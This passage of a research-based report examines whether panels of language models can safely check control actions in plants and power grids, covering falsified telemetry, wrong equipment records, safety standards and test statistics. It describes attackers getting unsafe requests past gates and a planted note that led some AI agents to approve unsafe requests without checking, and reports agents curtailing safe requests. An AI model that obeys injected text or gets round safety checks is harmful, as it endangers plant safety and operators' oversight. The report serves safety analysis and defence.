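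Reducing the weight of the solar reports closed most of the gap, but the operator must know in advance which source is suspect. When only the plants involved in the request sent false reports, the approach approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the inequality did, because sound reports from the other plants could help correct the estimate.

A panel of language models could treat a separate thermometer much as the estimating software treated the meters. If the snapshot lists 84 °C from one instrument and 91 °C from another, the models may average the two or dismiss the second as faulty. Kim's language models often disregarded a classifier that was right. It is therefore safer to give the separate reading to a fixed program that can block the action, even if the models see it too.

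#### An attacker who knows the check

The 3.1 per cent figure applies to an attack designed against the original gate. In the same study, an attacker who adapted to the new gate initially got 87 per cent of 143 fresh unsafe requests through. The measured voltage was sound, but the grid model still calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar plants' reports, so the attacker could make the rise look smaller than it was.

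Calculating the rise from export caps set by the operator, which the attacker could not change, cut unsafe approvals to 20 per cent. The gate that used meter readings in its estimate still had an unsafe approval rate of 78 per cent under the attack chosen for it. These figures cover only the kinds of attack tested.

The reactor check may have the same weakness. Its measured temperature comes from a separate thermometer, but the predicted rise of 3 degrees depends on the reactor's warming rate. If the program takes that rate from the original thermometer, the check is only partly independent.

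### Wrong records

A plant's records can be wrong even without an attack. Electricity in the simulated grid travels on three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar plant may connect to only one of them. In some cases the study recorded such a plant on the wrong phase. The shared-data gate then approved 42 per cent of the unsafe requests. This rate was lower than under attack, but separate meters reduced it less. The inequality reduced unsafe approvals to 28 per cent, or to 12 per cent when combined with the trial step.

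False telemetry mainly distorts the present voltage, and a separate meter can supply that figure instead. A wrong phase label also distorts the predicted effect of the action. Suppose a solar plant is on the same phase as a house whose meter correctly reads 1.041, but the records put the plant on another phase. The grid model predicts that the request will raise the house's voltage by 0.002, but the true rise is 0.012. The check calculates 1.043 and approves the request, and the voltage reaches 1.053. The smart meters' phase labels come from the same records, so the gate may also assign a correct reading to the wrong phase.

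In the trial step, the gate applies a half or a quarter of the requested change and compares the actual voltage rise with the predicted one. For the house in the example, half the change is predicted to raise the voltage by 0.001 but raises it by 0.006. The difference of 0.005 is about 3.5 times the random noise in two readings. A quarter of the change produces a difference of only 0.0025, or 1.8 times the noise, which is easy to mistake for chance. Most of the unsafe requests that got past the complete check in the wrong-phase cases had received only a quarter-size trial, which the gate uses when a half-size one might break the limit.

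The trial step alone did almost nothing against false telemetry, and 94 per cent of unsafe requests were still approved. A thermometer that always reads 7 degrees low still shows a 2-degree change as 2 degrees, so checking the change doesn't reveal the error. A plant therefore needs a separate measurement to check the actual value and a trial to check the predicted response.

Large errors in the records were easier to detect. When the records listed a switch in the wrong position, the tests for contradictory readings led the gate to reject every request, safe or unsafe, until someone corrected the record. That protects the grid but stops normal work. Smaller errors, such as an outdated figure for a line's electrical resistance, produced fewer contradictions and still led to unsafe approvals.

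#### Equipment that is weaker than its record

A wrong equipment rating can be even harder to detect. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a gate for a simulated transmission grid with 14 connection points. The gate simulates each proposed action and rejects it if, for example, it would overload a line or disconnect part of the grid. The actions came from a random generator, not a language model. The generator produced an unsafe action in 421 of 500 attacked trials, and the gate rejected all 421.

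This perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same grid model decided both which actions were unsafe and which to block. When Rafy made the lines' true capacity lower than the recorded capacity, the gate began to approve unsafe actions:

| Error | Unsafe actions approved at 5% error | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line capacity overstated | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
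| Measured demand off by up to this much, in either direction | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

Errors in measured demand partly cancelled because some were too high and others too low, but the capacity errors were all in the same direction. The line capacities in the simulation were artificial and chosen to make the limits matter, so the percentages will not apply to a real grid.

A similar record in the reactor's snapshot might give the cooling pump's capacity when new, although wear has since reduced it by 20 per cent. Every model would then overestimate the available cooling. Neither a separate thermometer nor a small increase in coolant flow would reveal the error, since the worn pump might still deliver the small increase. Either a recent test near full output has to show the pump's actual capacity, or the designers have to leave a margin for wear.

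### Agents that could read the meters themselves

The gate experiments did not show whether a language model would notice the false data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* therefore gave the proposer's job to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each model worked alone, so the trials did not test a panel. The models could run the estimate, predict an action's effect, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of the change before approving, reducing, rejecting or escalating the request. The tools labelled each piece of information with its source.

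The agents had the same estimate and grid model as the shared-data gate, so they were expected to fail as it had, but they did much better. With no gate in place, they read smart meters in 89 to 100 per cent of episodes without being told to. When the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, the agents reduced, rejected or escalated the request. They caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests with falsified reports, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate caused one every time.

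The 174 requests came from 29 grid situations, each tested with two forms of falsification on three models. If we count only the 29 situations, the true failure rate could still be around 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The attackers did not adapt to the agents' behaviour. The agents were cautious in ordinary operation too. In safe cases with sound data, they allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra export requested, while the trusting script with the separate-meter gate allowed 96 per cent.

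This result is encouraging for AI supervision, but it does not apply to a panel that receives a fixed snapshot, because the agents succeeded by being able to choose which separate readings to consult.

The agents were less reliable when the records were wrong. Of 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase label, Haiku caused a violation in 4, Sonnet in 1 and Opus in none. When the prompt included a written checking procedure, Haiku caused a violation in 1, Sonnet in 4 and Opus in 2. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance. But a script that followed the procedure exactly caused 6 violations, so the written rules were weaker than the gate's own statistical tests.

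A two-out-of-three vote might have blocked most of these errors. Without the written procedure, at most one of the 23 situations could have had violations by two models, because only Haiku and Sonnet failed, and Sonnet failed once. With the procedure, up to three situations could have had violations by two models. The results of a real vote might differ, because the agents often approved part of a request, and the voter would have to determine which partial approvals match.

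#### Requiring the check

Applying the separate-meter gate to the agents' decisions removed seven violations and added none. It removed every violation in the trials with falsified reports, but one violation remained in the trials with wrong phase labels.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves before deciding. When the call was optional, Haiku made it in 93 per cent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call mandatory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations with the optional call and 12 with the mandatory one, out of 164 unsafe requests in each case, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. The differences could be due to chance.

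The gate had wrongly approved almost all of the actions behind these violations, mostly because of wrong phase labels. Once a proposer reliably uses a check, the remaining errors are those the check cannot detect. Requiring the check still matters for a proposer that would otherwise skip it. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the call was voluntary, and none when it was mandatory, because the gate then blocked all of its actions.

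### Injected text as a common cause

A snapshot may also contain text, such as a maintenance note, an alarm comment or a supplier's instructions. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to influence the models that read it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. If all three models on a panel receive the same note, it can cause errors in all of them, just as a faulty thermometer can.

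*Agreement Is Not Assurance* repeated its trials with a note in which the company managing the solar plants stated that verification was not required. Haiku fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar plants making the request and none where the grid model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. At most one request could have had two wrong approvals, but the note was a single fixed sentence. An attacker who could try many wordings might find one that leads several models to approve an unsafe request at once.

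Searching for suspicious wording is a weak defence. In Rafy's simulation, a filter that looked for visible signs of injection still released 210 of the 421 unsafe actions, because the disguised instructions and the false procedures contained no such signs. Rafy's gate instead checks only what a command would do to the grid, so the wording of the text, which it does not read, cannot influence it. This design is based on the assumption that injected text could produce any correctly formatted command.

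Such a gate cannot determine whether an action serves the operator's purpose, so it would approve a harmful command that stays within every programmed limit. On the reactor, a planted note might lead all three models to cut the feed whenever an alarm sounds. Each cut could be safe, but the plant would lose production needlessly. If only one model received the notes, a planted note could not sway a majority, but the other two models would miss any genuine information in the notes.

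### Separate measurements and records

A plant should diversify its measurements and records as well as its models. For each item in the snapshot, the designers need to work out what it depends on and find a comparison that does not share that dependence. The reactor might use the following:

| Shared item | How it could mislead every model | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | The thermometer drifts or freezes | A thermometer of another design, and the heat carried off by the coolant |
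| Coolant flow | The flow meter reads high | The pump's power use, and how much the coolant warms |
| Pump capacity | The record predates wear | A recent test near full output |
| Valve label | The label belongs to a different valve | A small trial movement, with the response measured |
| Maintenance note | The note is false or planted | A fixed check that does not read notes |

A second source of evidence helps only if the fault does not affect it too. A second thermometer of the same design may fail in the same cold, as the A321's sensors did. A thermometer of a different design does not protect against an attacker who controls the network that carries both readings. Smart meters protected the grid well against false solar reports, but poorly against wrong phase labels that affected the meters too.

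The separate evidence must also arrive in time. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, but a request to export more solar power can usually wait that long. Reading a separate reactor thermometer takes seconds. A trial movement of the coolant valve may take several minutes to show its effect, and the earlier time budget for the faster warming left only four minutes before the command had to go out. The plant would therefore have to test valve labels and pump capacity during normal operation.

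Designers must also decide what happens when the separate evidence contradicts the snapshot. For the reactor, acting on the higher temperature until someone finds the fault is usually sensible, because unnecessary cooling does less harm than overheating. The A321 had no such safe choice, because acting on a falsely high angle of attack drove the nose down, while ignoring a true one could have allowed the wing to stall.

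## What is deployed, and what safety standards would accept

### AI in operating plants

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. The automation company Yokogawa built the agents with reinforcement learning, not language models (Yokogawa, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

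Yokogawa trained and tested the agents on a simulator of the plant, then deployed them in three phases, section by section. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. The plant's interlocks, fixed rules that block or force an action under set conditions, remained "fully intact", according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*. The existing protection should therefore act as before if the agents push the unit towards a limit.

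In the early results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and operators intervened much less often. These are the company's own figures from an evaluation still under way, and they measure efficiency. Yokogawa gives no count of trips or unsafe actions before and after the change. It describes the agents as coordinated but does not mention a vote, so they do not necessarily check one another.

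Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) have announced industrial agents that are still in development. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that the first uses will be cybersecurity, saving energy and monitoring control systems. The agents are meant to spot emerging problems, estimate their effects and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. The announcement does not specify which corrective actions count as critical decisions. The work reportedly builds on a system that has monitored the health of control equipment at the Chilean paper producer CMPC for three years, which is a much smaller responsibility than running a process.

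Neither announcement describes a consensus check. Companies rarely publish their decision logic in detail, so the omission is only weak evidence that no plant uses one.

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning in the peer-reviewed paper *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They judged none of the systems ready for use, three suitable for trials in the near term, and 63 fit only for research. Four papers, covering three trials, reported pilot use in the field, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 papers on control, 12 relied on simulation alone.

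In the strongest control trial, a language model chose temperature settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks and cut energy use by 47.9 per cent. The stakes were far lower than on the example reactor, which a bad decision could destroy, because a bad setting in an office makes people uncomfortable. Four papers in the review let a model act alone, all in low-stakes comfort or advisory roles, and none gave it unsupervised control of anything safety-critical, such as the emergency shutdown of a boiler. The review leaves out preprints and vendor demonstrations, so it may miss newer systems and failed ones.

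### Official guidance and law

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI connected to equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because AI may be unreliable and can make up plausible information.

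The document defines safety as physical safety, so this sentence clearly rules out a panel that decides whether the reactor needs an emergency shutdown, though it may not rule out one that adjusts coolant flow while separate equipment enforces the limit. But the agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. A panel that recommends actions to an operator fits this advice much better than one that carries them out automatically.

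CISA also asks operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI control. For the reactor, the plant might return to its conventional controller if two models stop replying, or if the separate thermometer differs from the snapshot by more than 3 °C. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a voting rule or a required failure rate.

Timo Lindfors, who runs the networking business of the IT company Advania, told the Finnish trade publication ETN that before AI makes a change, it should present a plan for undoing it. He knew of no Finnish industrial site where AI altered the network without human approval. His remarks concern data networks, where an operator can often undo a change by restoring the old settings, but restoring a reactor's old coolant setpoint does not by itself return the reactor to its earlier temperature.

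From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether that wording covers a language model that does not change after installation.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on high-risk AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name chemical reactors. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A panel that only adjusts setpoints is less likely to count as a safety component than one that replaces a trip.

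### What the standards ask of redundant channels

Two international standards govern most electronic protection in process plants. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs only occasionally, SIL 1 means that it fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

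The standards distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures happen when a part wears out or breaks, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of similar parts. Adding a second channel helps with these failures, after an allowance, such as a beta factor, for causes that could disable both channels. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design or software that every copy of the product shares. For these, IEC 61508 relies mainly on rigorous development and review rather than on multiplying failure probabilities.

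A language model's wrong answers are mostly of the second kind. Random sampling can make them look like the first, but in the resampling experiments, models kept giving the same wrong answer. A designer therefore cannot put a 5 per cent error rate into the 2oo3 formula and present the result as the reliability of a safety function.

IEC 61508 gives limited credit for diversity. It rates how well a component's development guards against systematic mistakes, and two sufficiently independent components can together reach one level higher than either has alone. Adding more components of the same rating does not raise the level again, so a third language model would add nothing under this rule. The first two would also need a rating to start with, which is hard to get for a model that learned its behaviour from vast amounts of text.

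An older experiment shows why engineers hesitate to treat neural networks as ordinary redundant channels. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) had pairs of small networks read 10,000 handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks agreed. One network misread 42 digits, another misread 49, and the two gave the same wrong answer 21 times. Requiring agreement therefore halved the better network's errors. If the errors had been independent, both networks would have misread the same image only about 0.2 times in 10,000, a reduction of about 200-fold.

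Those two networks had the same basic design. When Doran and Reif paired the first one with a network of a different design, the pair still agreed on 19 wrong digits. They point out that engineers normally use redundancy with devices whose workings they understand, such as temperature sensors, and doubt that the usual reasoning applies to networks. The networks were tiny by current standards and the task was simple, so the counts are weak evidence about today's language models.

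### Standards written for AI

A joint committee of the IEC and ISO has begun to fill the gap. Its 2024 publication, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. Its control measures include redundancy, ensembles and diversity, so voting among AI models is a recognised approach. The report also lists a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system within safe limits, similar to the deterministic validator described earlier.

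TR 5469 also lists problems that make AI hard to verify, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift over time. The reactor panel has the first problem because nobody can write down the right answer to every snapshot it might receive, whereas an engineer can fully specify a trip that must act at 95 °C.

A successor, TS 22440, will turn some of this guidance into requirements. A project notice from the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists three uses that its first part covers:

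- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects a system controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing and verifying safety functions

A language-model panel with a conventional trip behind it falls under the second use. TS 22440 is meant to be used with the existing functional-safety standards, so it will not let AI bypass them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

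### How much credit a consensus check could claim

Process engineers often use a layer-of-protection analysis to decide how much protection a plant needs. They estimate how often something happens that could start an accident, multiply by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the frequency the company is willing to tolerate. Each layer must be testable and must act on the specific hazard in time, without depending on the initial fault or on any other layer in the calculation.

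IEC 61511 allows a risk reduction factor of at most 10 to be claimed for a protective function in a control system that does not meet the standard, however well the function performs. SIL 1 begins at that factor. A consensus check that runs on ordinary computers and writes setpoints through the control system would fall under the same limit, regardless of how many models it uses. Three models that each answer 90 per cent of alarms correctly form one layer with a maximum factor of 10, not three layers with a combined factor of 1,000.

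Even the factor of 10 may be too high. In the earlier example where half the alarms were hard cases, the 2oo3 vote was wrong 18 per cent of the time, which is a factor of about 5.5. All three models would choose the right action on only 59 per cent of alarms. A layer that required unanimity would fail on the other 41 per cent, because a deadlock leaves the reactor uncorrected.

Suppose the reactor loses its coolant supply once in ten years and its relief valve fails on one demand in 100. With no other protection, the reactor would rupture about once in 1,000 years. If the company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years, the safety instrumented system must work on 99 demands out of 100. Crediting the panel with a tenfold risk reduction would let the company install a system that works on only 9 demands out of 10.

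| Design | Safety system fails on | Panel fails on | Rupture once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the panel | 1 demand in 100 | 4 in 10 | 250,000 years |
| Credit of 10, which the panel earns | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 years |
| Credit of 10, but the panel does worse | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 25,000 years |

If the panel is given credit, it replaces other protection, and if it then performs worse than claimed, the plant misses its target by a factor of four at the frequencies assumed here. Without credit, the panel adds a margin of unknown size to a plant that already meets its target.

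These figures also assume that the layers fail independently. If the panel and the safety system read the same thermometer, a drift in its reading disables both, so their failure probabilities can't be multiplied. An operator who responds to alarms often counts as a separate layer, but not if they follow the panel's recommendation, because they then depend on the panel.

A consensus check also cannot count as protection against the panel's own mistakes. If three models approve a harmful increase in feed, the vote has already failed by the time the reactor starts to overheat. At best, voting makes the panel start fewer accidents, and even then IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system creates dangerous demands less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

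It is therefore sensible to start by giving the panel no credit for reducing risk. If a plant needs more protection, it can build the separate-thermometer check from the previous section as a safety function under IEC 61511, with its own sensor, logic and valve. That function could receive credit whether or not the plant also uses a panel.

#### Why the safety instrumented system should stay

A safety instrumented system may also use two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, often among three temperature sensors. Technicians can check each sensor against a reference and replace it if it drifts, and the logic always gives the same output for the same input. A periodic test can therefore show that the function still works as specified. If a language model answers one test prompt correctly, that gives much less assurance that it will respond correctly to the next alarm.

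The trip at 95 °C also needs no diagnosis, so it works even when nobody understands what is going wrong, which is when the models are most likely to share a mistake. The tutorial on fault-tolerant control by Vyas and colleagues likewise keeps the language model subordinate to interlocks and safety instrumented systems and never gives it authority to execute an action.

### Gathering evidence for a check

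CISA recommends testing AI first on purpose-built test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production that include real control hardware, and only then in the plant. A consensus check should first run in the plant without any authority over it. The panel receives live snapshots and records its decisions, while operators run the plant as before. The operators should not see the panel's recommendations, because their decisions would then no longer be an independent comparison.

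This stage shows how often the models reply in time, how often they disagree and how often they propose intervening when nothing is wrong. The last figure needs comparing with how often intervention is necessary. If 10 snapshots in 1,000 require action and the panel wrongly proposes one in 5 per cent of the rest, it will make about 50 needless proposals for every 10 useful ones.

When the panel runs without authority, engineers cannot observe what its actions would have done, because the plant follows the operator's actions. Where the two differ, engineers have to simulate both. The operator may also have been wrong, so agreement with the operator is an imperfect measure of success.

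Serious faults are too rare to wait for, so testers have to create them. On a simulator connected to real control hardware, they might hold the reactor thermometer's reading constant, let it drift by seven degrees, swap two valve labels, overstate the pump's capacity, add a false maintenance note or delay one model's reply past the deadline. They should test each fault alone and in combination with others, and count unsafe approvals, false rejections and failures to decide separately.

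#### Counting coincident failures

The test record has to keep every model's answer as well as the vote. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5 per cent of 3,000 cases. If their errors are independent, or if they share the hard cases from the earlier example, the results would look like this:

| Models wrong on the same case | Independent errors | Shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,572 | 2,681 |
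| One | 406 | 208 |
| Two | 21 | 90 |
| All three | 0.4 | 21 |

Each column contains 450 individual errors, so the models' accuracy scores are identical. The shared errors appear only in the last two rows. A plant that finds 21 cases where all three models were wrong should read them one by one, because a fact missing from the snapshot may explain many of them. If so, adding that fact would help more than replacing a model.

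#### How many trials

If a check fails with probability p on each case and the cases are independent, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, testers need enough cases to bring this down to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995, the figure of about 3,000 failure-free cases quoted earlier. Any failure raises the number:

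| Claimed failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The testers must choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If they correct the prompt after a failure, they are testing a new system and must restart the count.

A plant with five serious alarms a year would need six years to collect 29 and about 600 years to collect 2,995. Real operation can therefore support a factor of 10 at best. Simulating the remaining cases would not raise the credit, because the limit in IEC 61511 applies to any protective function that does not meet the standard.

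The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, a condition that is easy to break. Running 300 scenarios ten times each with different sensor noise does not produce 3,000 independent cases. If the outcomes of repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 330 independent cases, and zero failures would support claiming only that the failure rate is below about one in 110.

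The test cases must also represent the situations in which the plant would consult the panel. Because nobody knows the exact mix of future faults, reporting a result for each type of fault is safer than reporting one average. Zero failures in 300 sensor faults supports a claim of at most one failure in 100 for sensor faults, regardless of the results of other tests.

#### After a model update

All of this evidence applies only to the configuration that the testers used. Neubauer and colleagues note that providers of online models sometimes update them silently, so the same prompt can reach a different model from one month to the next. Changing one model can alter which errors the panel's models share, even if that model becomes more accurate.

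Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the exact model version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios whenever the version changes. They would accept an update if the validator still approves the model's actions, even if the wording of its answers has changed. They also expect updates to break the answer format more often than the reasoning. For a panel, each replay should also repeat the count of coincident failures, because the validator's approval does not show whether the models have started to make the same mistakes.

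A short replay reliably catches only large changes. If an update introduces a new error in one case in 100, a set of 200 scenarios has an 87 per cent chance of showing it. If the error affects one case in 1,000, the chance is 18 per cent. A plant that relies on a claimed error rate of one in 1,000 has to repeat the full 3,000 cases. At the prices in Alhazmi's study, the model fees for those cases would be about $9,200, so the larger cost is writing the scenarios and judging the answers. Some scenarios have to stay hidden from the people who tune the prompts, or they will gradually fit the panel to the test.

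Keeping the same model version only postpones the problem if the provider later withdraws it. Models that the plant runs on its own computers avoid this, though they may be less capable. With online models, the plant can run the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect decisions. It can also replace one panel member at a time, so that testers can trace a rise in shared errors to a single change.
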